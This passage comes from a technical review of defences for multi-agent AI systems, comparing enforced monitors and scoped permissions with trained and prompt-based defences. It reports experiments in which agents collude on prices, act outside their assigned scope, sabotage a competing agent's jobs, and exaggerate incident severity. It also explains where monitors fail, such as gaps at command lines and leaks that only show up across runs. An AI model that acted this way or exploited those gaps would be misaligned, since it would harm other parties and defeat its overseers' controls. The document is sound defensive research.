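The agents tried to collude despite the sanctions. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so in most runs the agents began to divide the market and then changed course.

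### Whether sanctions are a constraint or an incentive

A suspension passes the test for a design-level constraint, because the software sets production to zero even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. A fine fails the test because the agent can't avoid paying it but can still choose the same quantities again. Fines work only if the model pursues profit, which these agents did because they were prompted to maximise it.

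Since fines were far more common than suspensions, the fall from 50.0 to 5.6 percent is mostly evidence that incentives enforced by software work. An attacker who had hijacked one of the firms could keep breaking the rules and let its owner pay the fines. The agents in the invoice system earn no profit, so a fine would have no obvious meaning for them. The closest equivalent would be withdrawing a permission after repeated violations, which would be a design constraint.

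The experiment also does not show how much of the effect came from the fines. In every round, the agents in the enforced condition read a notice that listed what the software was monitoring, gave each firm's status and advised them to diversify across products. This feedback was more specific and more frequent than the written prohibition. A condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The software monitored the features that the researchers used to grade the runs, so agents that learned to avoid sanctions would get better grades even if they found another way to keep profits high.

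### A prompt that stopped collusion in another market

The written prohibition barely worked in that market, but a prompt in a different experiment was effective. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents set prices for similar products. Each unit cost $1 to make. Independent competitors would be expected to charge about $1.47, and a monopolist $1.92.

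Two GPT-5-mini agents told to value future profits settled on an average price of $2.31. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, which didn't specify how, the price fell to $1.04. Prices ended close to cost in three of the four pairings they tested. In the fourth, where only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the price was $1.44, about the competitive level.

The instruction changed almost nothing when both agents cared only about immediate profit, because they charged $1.05 even without it. In the other pairings, it ended the collusion but pushed prices too low. A price of $1.04 leaves a margin of 4 cents, compared with 47 cents under normal competition, so the agents had also stopped pursuing their owners' legitimate profits.

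Both experiments included GPT-5 Mini, so the choice of model does not explain why they disagree:

| | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Keppo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents choose | Quantities of two products | The price of one product |
| What counts as collusion | Specialisation and concentration | Prices above the competitive level |
| The instruction | Bans three practices and tells each firm to maximise its own profit independently | Tells agents to avoid collusion |
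| Runs per pairing | 15 | 5 |
| Effect on two GPT-5 Mini agents | Average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 | Price fell from $2.31 to $1.04 |

The most likely explanation is that the instruction was easier to follow in the pricing experiment, where an agent can avoid collusion by charging less. In the market with two products, costs differ between the products, so a firm that competes honestly will also specialise to some extent, and the agent has to work out how much specialisation counts as collusion. The prohibition also included an instruction to keep maximising profit, which conflicts with avoiding collusion.

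The measures also differ. A firm that responded to the prohibition by making more of its main product would lower the price for consumers but still receive a bad grade. Average total profit fell by about 4 percent under the prohibition, which is consistent with a small effect that the grades mostly missed. Testing both instructions in both markets, and measuring prices as well as specialisation, would show which of these differences matters most. Until someone does that, a prompt against collusion is worth including, but designers shouldn't rely on it to work.

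### Differences between agents, and shared models

Keppo and colleagues also tested whether differences between agents make collusion harder. They ran most of these tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, with ten runs per pairing.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both valuing future profits | 22% |
| One values future profits, one only immediate profit | 10% |
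| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm | 2% or 8% |
| Two language models of different sizes | 21% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The result for past prices is the most relevant to system design, because software can control what each agent sees. Collusion is stable only if a seller that undercuts its partner expects to be punished later, and a partner that can't see the price cut can't punish it. In the paper's model, a seller earns π_d in the round when it undercuts, π_c per round while both collude and π* per round under competition, and its partner notices the cut with probability ρ. The seller keeps colluding only if it values the next round's profit, relative to this round's, by at least:

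(π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_c + ρ·(π_c − π*))

Suppose a seller earns 12 per round by cheating on a collusive agreement, 10 by keeping to it and 6 after it breaks down. If its partner always notices cheating, the seller will keep colluding only if it values next round's profit at least 0.33 times as much as this round's. If the partner notices only a quarter of the time, that threshold rises to 0.67, so fewer sellers are patient enough to collude.

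Restricting the data did not eliminate collusion. With GPT-5-mini, prices were 57 percent above the competitive level when both agents saw everything and still 42 percent above it when only one did. Many cooperative systems need agents to see each other's work, so this constraint suits competing agents or independent reviewers better than teams.

Using different language models reduced collusion much less. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices almost unchanged. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixed pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. Differences in goals, information and method seem to matter more than which company trained the model.

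That finding is only indirect evidence about agents that behave alike without any agreement. In both markets, agents could usually react to each other's past choices, so similar behaviour may have come from that interaction and not from a shared model. Studying two payment approvers that never interact would avoid this ambiguity. If both run on the same model and overlook the same false invoice, blocking communication between them doesn't prevent the mistake. Researchers could test this directly by giving pairs of isolated approvers the same invoices and counting how often both make the same mistake, first when they share a model and then when they run on different ones. A company that can't run such a test could replace one approver with software that compares the account number on the invoice with the company's supplier list, since that check doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

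## Staying within assigned scope compared with preventing harm

An agent can do something its permissions allow but nobody asked for, and it can do exactly what someone asked and still cause damage. Permission, assignment and harm are therefore separate questions, and these three cases show each pair coming apart:

| Case | Permitted? | Assigned? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for suggestions on which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some promotions | Yes | No | Yes |
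| A user asks an agent to share a folder, which happens to contain a restricted document | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user asks for a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and a strict payment list blocks it | No | Yes | Yes |

The first case comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the second, from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), an employee wants to send a new engineer everything in the onboarding folder. The personnel department has temporarily put a document with guidance on pay in that folder. The third happened in the *aiAuthZ* test of a payment gateway.

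Agents often act outside their assigned scope, even when doing so causes no direct harm. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran them on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent toolkits. The software allowed the out-of-scope action in every task, so only the agent's own restraint could prevent it. Agents took such an action in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9 percent when the action did direct harm and 20.8 percent when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that counts only direct harm would therefore miss many out-of-scope actions.

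In 87 matched pairs, ordinary pressures in the task led agents out of scope more often (23.5 percent) than malicious text did (17.6 percent). Agents that consulted the user before finishing left their scope less often than those that didn't (14.0 percent compared with 21.6 percent), but this doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents chose when to ask. The true rates may be higher, since the researchers counted only the out-of-scope actions they had specified in advance.

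### How a reference monitor works

A reference monitor can enforce permissions, assignments or any other rule that software can evaluate. The US government's standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE. Suppose an agent has to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to the user, and the document contains planted text asking for internal data. FORGE works as follows:

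1. Software around the agents records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent tries to send an email, the software pauses the call.
3. The monitor collects the relevant facts. Here, the recipient is outside the company, and the agent has read both an untrusted document and a confidential file.
4. The monitor applies its rules. One of them denies any outside email that depends on both untrusted and confidential material, and a denial overrides any rule that would allow the action.
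5. The software cancels the email and tells the agent why.

This resembles SEAgent's graph of information flow. FORGE's rules use Datalog, a logic language in which every check finishes and gives a single answer. The guarantee holds if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. It covers only compliance with the rules, so the monitor will allow a harmful action if the rules permit it.

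Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a multi-agent system for monitoring drug safety. With instructions alone, the agents accessed data from the US drug regulator without authorisation 40 times over 15 trials. With FORGE they never did so and still got all 15 answers right, though the runs took about 20 percent longer. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

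Where a monitor sits determines which actions it can check. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool layer receives only the actions an agent declares, and places its own monitor on all input and output instead. *CONTINUITY* (2026) notes that an agent could send the same data out by email, through a browser or from a command line, so a rule about the email tool covers only one route. Command lines are especially hard to monitor because, according to *Tether* (2026), existing monitors assume structured calls with a known meaning and an explicit target, which typed commands often lack.

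A monitor can enforce rules without information about an agent's intentions, but it needs the facts that those rules refer to. The monitor in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) works only on the effects it intercepts, and the paper's proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. In the invoice system, a monitor could check the payee, the amount and the path of the request, but it could check whether the goods had arrived only if someone had recorded the delivery.

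### The same bad request under different permissions

A monitor changes the consequences of a model's bad choice but doesn't improve the choice. Ordinary experiments make it hard to tell whether a better outcome came from the policy or from the model's choice, because they rerun the model under each policy and it may happen to choose better in one run. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this with "paired replay", which records the model's next request after it reads planted text, then submits that identical request under a broad credential and under three credentials limited to the task.

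The test used five small open models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Across 6,374 valid decisions, the models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. Of these actions, 1,649 went through with the broad credential and none with the limited credentials. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so their failure can't be attributed to the limits.

As Hagverdiyev notes, correct software should produce this zero. The more useful result is that the system can stay safe even when an agent is thoroughly fooled. The limits covered only which action the agent took and what it acted on. In an earlier trial, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and the limited credential allowed both payments because they were within the task.

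### Two simulated workplaces with no attacker's text

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, November 2026) studied agents that could interfere with another agent's work without any planted instructions to do so. It defines a "crossing" as an action that the software permits but the agent's instructions don't assign to it, and that changes something belonging to the other agent. A program identified crossings by comparing each logged action with a written record of who owned what, so no model had to judge them.

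Each episode had two agents running on the same model, in one of two workplaces:

- In the software-release workplace, each agent had to get its own release through a series of jobs by round 12, using a shared pool of machines. Its role let it cancel or restart the other agent's jobs too. With good play, an agent could finish by round 9 or 10 without doing so.
- In the security workplace, each agent had to resolve one incident before a deadline, and to do so it needed a shared escalation slot. Its role let it change the severity of either incident or remove one from the queue.

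The main experiment took place in the release workplace and varied three things while the permissions stayed the same. The first was the reward. If S_i is an agent's own score and S_j the other agent's, its reward was:

R_i = (1 − λ)·S_i + λ·(50 + (S_i − S_j)/2)

The reward depends only on the agent's own score when λ = 0, and only on the difference between the two agents' scores when λ = 1. When λ = 1, an agent that is going to score 0 while the other scores 100 gets a reward of 0, but if it ruins the other agent's release, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50. The second factor was whether the agent's list of candidate actions included the one against the other agent, and the third was whether the prompt stated what that action would achieve. The tool for that action was available throughout.

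These are the episodes with a crossing, out of 52 for each combination:

| Reward | Action against the colleague | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed, payoff not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

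None of the four conditions combined in the first row produced a crossing in any model. When the action was on the list and the reward was competitive, crossings clearly increased in all three models if the payoff was also stated. Competition without a stated payoff had a statistically clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5.

Kanchi concludes that the presentation of an action, not permission, governs this behaviour. The experiment can't rule out an effect of permissions, because it never varied them, but it does show that broad permissions alone weren't enough to make these agents interfere. GLM-5 returned empty text in 28 to 35 percent of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its zeros may reflect a failure to respond.

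A smaller pilot in the security workplace gives another reason not to treat the list as a safeguard. Kanchi writes that no model crossed when the action was absent from the list, but the pilot's table shows that GLM-5 did in 1 of 10 episodes. An agent can still think of using a tool it has, so leaving the action off the list is only a model-level defence.

### Newer models that declined

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 crossed in none of 100 episodes across the two workplaces. Twenty of those episodes left the action off the list, a condition in which older models rarely crossed either. The most informative comparison is the pilot condition that listed the action and stated its effect, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10 episodes and the two newer models each crossed in none of 10. With so few episodes, either newer model could still have a true rate of up to about 26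 percent in that condition. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was in a test.

GPT-6 Astra never crossed in the pilot either, but it returned no text on almost all of its calls, so its result is weak evidence of restraint.

About 88 percent of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28 percent mentioned ownership or scope. These stated reasons matter for security because a model that refuses to commit sabotage on moral grounds may still tidy up a colleague's queue without being asked if that looks helpful. Kanchi didn't test this, but Zhang and colleagues' results on other models make it a reasonable concern.

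### Blocking the crossings

Kanchi then tested two defences in a revised security workplace. Both agents could now meet their deadlines with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline was avoidable. One defence, a fixed monitor, refused every action on an incident that the calling agent didn't own. The other, a judging model smaller than the agents' models, read each proposed call and the list of owners before allowing or refusing it.

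The table counts the episodes with a crossing and the episodes in which the other agent missed its deadline, out of 40 for each combination:

| Outcome and defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, no defence | 3 | 27 | 24 |
| Crossing, fixed monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, judging model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed deadline, no defence | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Missed deadline, fixed monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
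| Missed deadline, judging model | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The monitor was guaranteed to produce zero crossings because it blocked exactly the actions that were logged as crossings. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, because the agents could have found other ways to hinder each other. Both agents finished in all 40 episodes on every model with the monitor, compared with only 16 on Sonnet 4.5 and 21 on DeepSeek without a defence.

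The judging model stopped crossings as well as the monitor did and wrongly blocked nothing under the study's planned definition. But the test was easy, with two incidents, two clear owners and agents that did not try to fool the model. The model also added 10 to 30 model calls per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each, while the monitor added none. The fixed monitor is the better choice when ownership is this clear.

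### Harm through an agent's own task

The one remaining missed deadline occurred even though no agent acted outside its assigned scope. The escalation slot went to the most severe incident, which could displace a less severe one already holding the slot. An agent could therefore delay another agent by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. The monitor allowed this because changing that severity was part of the agent's assignment. The judging model also allowed it, because it based its decisions on which incidents a call named.

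Kanchi found two such misreports by GLM-5 and one by DeepSeek under the monitor, and two by Sonnet 4.5 under the judging model. Only one of the five made the other agent miss its deadline. These cases show that the route exists, but not that it is common. They also don't show whether blocking crossings makes agents more likely to misreport, because Kanchi gives counts only for the defended episodes.

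Software could stop this misreport by comparing the reported severity with the level the incident warrants. The simulation's designer knew that level, but in a real security team the agent handling the incident may supply it. The team would then need a separate source, such as an alert system the agent can't edit.

### Whether permissions can follow the task

Kanchi argues that organisations can't solve the problem by tightening permissions. Permissions belong to roles and change slowly, while assignments can change every hour, and no organisation issues a new access policy for each ticket. Kanchi therefore concludes that least privilege for each task is "not achievable at scale". The mismatch is real, but the paper has no measurements to support such a strong conclusion.

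Several systems already narrow permissions at run time, including AgenTRIM, Progent and PAuth. Hagverdiyev describes a revised version of Progent in which a language model can propose new rules during a task. Software checks whether a change narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and only widening needs approval. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives agents no standing privileges. Every change to a company's cloud systems must go through a broker, which acts only on a certificate issued for that change. *ActGov* (2026) authorises each tool call separately because fixed limits are hard to maintain for long-running agents, a problem Kanchi also describes.

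In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) goes further and ties each permission to one exact effect. The service checks the approval at the moment it makes the change, and the permission expires after a single use. The timing matters because in 12 of the 17 security advisories he reviewed for three agent products, an approval didn't cover what the software did, and in the other five, an approval outlasted the facts that had justified it.

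Kanchi's own monitor is also a counterexample. According to the paper, the monitor enforces assignments and leaves permissions broad. But if every call has to pass through it, an agent can carry out only actions that are both permitted (P) and assigned (D). Since D is a subset of P, those are exactly the actions in D, which is least privilege for the task.

Enforcement therefore seems achievable, but determining what an agent has been assigned is harder. If a ticket system records who owns each incident, a monitor could get the assignment directly from it. When the assignment exists only in the wording of a request, the system has to interpret that wording, which is why PAuth sometimes had to ask the user. There are no published results for any of these systems from a large organisation with constantly changing work, so it would be fairer to call enforcement unproven at scale than unachievable.

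### Why checks on single actions do not add up

Even a monitor that knows every assignment can approve a series of steps that together break a rule. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) distinguishes violations that a monitor can find within one run from those it can find only by comparing runs.

In one test of cumulative disclosure, an agent running on Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Each disclosure was acceptable, but in 22 of 60 runs they added up to more than the user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task barely helped, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. The remedy for this kind of violation is a monitor that tracks earlier disclosures. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded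 the limit, even without a guard.

The second kind is harder. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why she is busy. In one run, her busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slots are free, but the busy one is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Either offer is fine on its own, but the difference between them shows that the assistant's choice may depend on information it had no right to use. An outsider who learned the pattern could work out why she is busy.

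Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive context. D now stands for the part of that context the agent may use, such as which slots are free. obs is the agent's disclosure, and α picks out the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the times offered.

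A monitor can't enforce this rule by checking single runs. If t and t′ are the same run, the condition always holds, because everything in a run equals itself, so no run breaks the rule on its own. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run and detect no violations, however capable the model inside it.

When nine language models checked one action at a time, eight never blocked the scheduling violation in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged it every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. The published comparison didn't have the models judge harmless pairs side by side, so it doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms. False alarms matter because an agent may offer different times at random, and distinguishing chance from a leak takes many runs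 and gives only a statistical answer.

The theorem doesn't rule out every defense. If false alarms are acceptable, a monitor could block every message the agent sends after reading why a slot is busy. A better option is to give the agent only the list of free slots, which removes the problem without a monitor. This familiar limit on an agent's data works here because the task doesn't require the reasons. It is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. Pandey and colleagues found no such leaks from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 runs designed to reveal them.

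### Checking effects

Severity misreporting and the shared folder need a different remedy. A monitor can detect either violation from a single run if it is given the incident's true severity or the document's read permissions. Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, supplies such facts and checks the effects an action would have.

Sentinel keeps a graph of the organisation's people, documents, projects and groups. Before an agent sends, shares or deletes anything, Sentinel translates the action into changes to that graph, applies them to a temporary copy and tests the result against seven rules. In the onboarding case, the copy gains a link from the pay document to the new engineer. That breaks the rule on who may receive personnel documents, so Sentinel blocks the action. If the facts are incomplete or the rule is less strict, it asks the user.

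Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 risky requests and 60 safe ones. The users meant well, and nothing the models could read showed which documents or contacts were restricted. The system prompt also told the models not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably made mistakes more likely. Each model broke policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Adding the general rules to the prompt cut total violations from 286 to 122 out of 300, even though the models still lacked the facts about individual documents and people.

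Human reviewers decided which runs were violations. Sentinel classified 93.0 percent of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8 percent for a simple filter that searched the visible content for sensitive terms. Sentinel raised five false alarms and missed 37 of about 300 violations, though in ten of those misses it asked the user for clarification. The test conditions favoured Sentinel, because the same researchers wrote the rules and the test cases and gave it a complete graph.

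Real records have gaps, and Sentinel caught fewer violations when its graph was incomplete. In a separate test, Wu and Gong randomly deleted entries from the graph. Sentinel caught all the violations with the full graph, 87 percent with a tenth of the entries missing and 52 percent with half missing. Missing labels for who counts as internal or external reduced detection the most. An organisation that wants to check effects should therefore probably put more effort into keeping its records accurate than into writing cleverer rules.

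Nobody has tested Sentinel on competing agents. To catch the misreport in Kanchi's workplace, its graph would have to include the queue, the severity each incident warrants and how a change affects the other agent's deadline. *DelegateGuard*, which ties authority to a purpose, would need the same facts, because exaggerating severity can look like part of the assigned work. Even then, someone would have to decide when it is unfair to delay the other agent, since an accurate report of a severe incident also delays that agent's work.

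Simpler effects are much easier to check. If the payments agent tries to pay the same invoice twice, both transfers can have the right recipient, the right amount and a valid permission. But a monitor that looks up the invoice in the company's ledger would find the first payment and refuse the second.

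## Design-level constraints compared with model-level defences

A monitor that checks a company's ledger will block a second payment of the same invoice, whatever the payments agent was trying to do. Training makes the agent less likely to attempt that payment. Developers made their models much harder to fool in 2026, which raises the question of how much security the restrictions around a model still add.

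### How model-level defences work

Many developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The system prompt usually ranks above the user, and the user ranks above anything a tool returns. Developers show the model conversations in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. The mail agent should then treat an order inside an email as part of the email's content and not carry it out.

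This works only if the model can identify the source of each piece of text. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses software to put the designer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections divided by reserved markers. The software also deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. The researchers then trained models on examples in which the data contained a stray instruction and the correct answer ignored it. SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, pairs each example with two answers, one that follows the real instruction and another that follows the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer the first. Both are mainly model-level defences, because only the training keeps the model from following instructions in the data section.

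Neither method does much against false information. An invoice with the attacker's account number contains no stray instruction for the model to ignore. Messages between agents are also hard to sort into instructions and data. The payments agent has to treat the orchestrator's message as an instruction, even though the account number in it came from an email.

Training against injection needs a large supply of attacks, and human testers can't write enough of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes generating attacks with a model that trains against defending models, so that each side improves as the other does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI uses the results to train its new models.

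The easiest model-level defence to add is a security prompt, which tells the agent what to refuse or when to ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of one with agents that worked in office applications such as email, messaging and sales software, where instructions were ambiguous and files were easy to confuse. OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. A written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut the rate of these outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which probably left fewer such outcomes for the policy to prevent.

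### Detectors and judging models

Detectors that scan text for attacks and models that approve or refuse actions fall between design-level constraints and model-level defences, because software imposes the check but a model makes the decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, classes detectors as probabilistic controls, in contrast to deterministic ones such as sandboxes and limits on network access.

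Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested judging models that read the original task and the agent's proposed tool call, then allow or block the call. The test set had 1,081 calls in Chinese and English, and the malicious ones came from injected text, poisoned documents in a shared knowledge base, or malicious plugins. Five judging models caught 93.0 to 98.5 percent of the calls from injected text and poisoned documents. Calls from malicious plugins were harder to catch, and the better-balanced judges caught 75 to 94 percent of them.

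False alarms were the main drawback. The best-balanced judge that ran on local hardware caught 98 percent of attacks but also blocked roughly 10 to 20 percent of harmless calls. Running two judges in sequence reduced the false alarm rate to between 1.9 and 6.7 percent and still caught about 92 percent of attacks. When attacks are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of blocked calls. Ge calculates that if one call in 100 is malicious, only 22.7 percent of the calls that the best local judge blocks would be real attacks.

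The judge also caused nearly all the delay. A complete system with a sandbox, a judge, authorisation between agents and an audit log took a median of about 980 milliseconds per call, and everything except the judge took about 18 milliseconds. Ge's attackers knew nothing about the judge and did not adapt to it, so it would probably catch a smaller share of a determined attacker's attempts.

### Injection rates for recent models

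Developers now publish the results of injection tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI tests its models on indirect attacks that GPT-Red generates. The security company Gray Swan also tests them on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, which cover coding, computer use and other tools. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. Digital Applied (2026) and VentureBeat give figures from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

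| Model and month of publication | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison | The same | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |
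| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |

Astra was about 18 times harder to fool than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own attacks but only about three times harder on Gray Swan's. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may partly have learned to resist that attacker's particular methods. Gray Swan's test is therefore a better guide to how Astra would perform against attackers it wasn't trained on.

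Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded at very different rates depending on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, 17.8 percent succeeded on the first attempt, and at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance, the 200-attempt figure would have been almost 100 percent, so some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others. A single average hides this difference, and an attacker would look for the easier scenarios.

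Multi-agent systems often run their sub-agents on cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol's rate on indirect attacks was about 14 times Astra's, if the two tests were equally hard. But cheaper models are not always weaker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates of 3.32 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, both slightly better than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 percent. A company therefore needs the result for each model it uses, especially the one that reads its incoming mail.

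Google's models are harder to assess because the system card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute attack success rates, according to VentureBeat. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but the result is at least evidence that attacks on Google's models sometimes succeed.

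The largest public test had a similar result. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to hijack AI agents without their users noticing, run with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. The 464 contestants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks then recorded on a Gray Swan benchmark, so models have continued to improve since the competition.

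### Two studies of multi-agent systems

System cards mostly describe agents that work alone. Two studies from 2026 tested defences in whole multi-agent systems. One tested security prompts, and the other mainly tested constraints around the agents.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems* (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026), a study published by Google, compared an ordinary coding assistant made of several sub-agents with a version that had about 500 tokens of security guidelines applied across all the sub-agents. Paul and Nandy instead put four controls at the boundaries between their six agents.

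| | Roshan and Nagesh | Paul and Nandy |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The prompts of all sub-agents | Message signing, cleaning of inputs and outputs, tool limits and anomaly detection |
| Attacks | More than 150 with one message and 32 with several | 14 types: 3 from users, 4 through tools, 4 through messages between agents and 3 through the orchestrator |
| Success before and after | 19.48% to 2.60% with one message; 75.00% to 46.88% with several | 31.2% to 4.2% overall |

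The single-message result and Paul and Nandy's overall result are both reductions of about 87 percent. The studies used different systems and different attacks, so the similar figures don't show that the two approaches are equally good.

Roshan and Nagesh's results for longer conversations are more worrying. Their percentages correspond to 24 successful attacks out of 32 before the assistant was hardened and 15 after. Attackers then needed more effort and more messages to succeed, and they shifted to disguising harmful requests as part of the assistant's normal work. Limits on tools might not stop this either, because a coding assistant needs permission to write and run code. Roshan and Nagesh recommend analysing the agent's state and the user's intent while the task runs, which again requires a model's judgement.

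Paul and Nandy's four controls are not all of the same kind. Signing and tool limits follow fixed rules, while the cleaning step and the anomaly detector have to recognise something suspicious. These are the effects they report for each:

| Control | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Signing messages and recording their origin | 91% fewer successful attacks through messages between agents |
| Cleaning text at every boundary | 78% fewer successful attacks through tool outputs, which had succeeded 43% of the time |
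| Limiting tools by role | No agent used a tool outside its role |
| Detecting unusual communication | Caught 84% of attacks that tried to manipulate the orchestrator |

Each control mostly addressed a different route, so none of them was enough by itself. If signing affected only the four attack types that travel through messages between agents, and the overall rate is an average over all 14 types, signing alone would have lowered that rate from 31.2 percent to only about 23 percent.

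Paul and Nandy also report that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85 percent of the time against the best single defences. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.2 percent for all four controls, which comes from a fixed set of attack texts. Layering probably helps against adaptive attackers too, but these figures don't measure how much.

Studies that compare written and enforced rules on the same system give more direct evidence. In the drug-safety system that Palumbo and colleagues studied, the FORGE monitor stopped the unauthorised data requests that agents had made when they were given only instructions. In the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforced sanctions reduced collusion far more than a written prohibition did. But neither study used the most resistant models of late 2026. A fuller test would run one current system with neither defence, with each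 alone and with both, and let the attacker adapt within a fixed number of attempts. It would count completed legitimate tasks as well as successful attacks.

### Guarantees, costs and adaptive attackers

| | Model-level defence | Design-level constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None for a single attempt, but a lower rate of bad choices | The software refuses a forbidden action every time |
| Attacks covered | Anything the model recognises, including misuse of a permitted tool | Only actions that a rule forbids |
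| Main assumption | Real attacks resemble those in training and testing | Every action passes through the check, and the rules and records are right |
| Legitimate work lost | Little, according to developers | None in some tests and a large share in others |
| Delay | Almost none | Under a millisecond for a fixed rule, or about a second for a judging model |
| When attackers adapt | Success rises with skill and the number of attempts | Forbidden actions stay blocked, so attackers turn to permitted ones |

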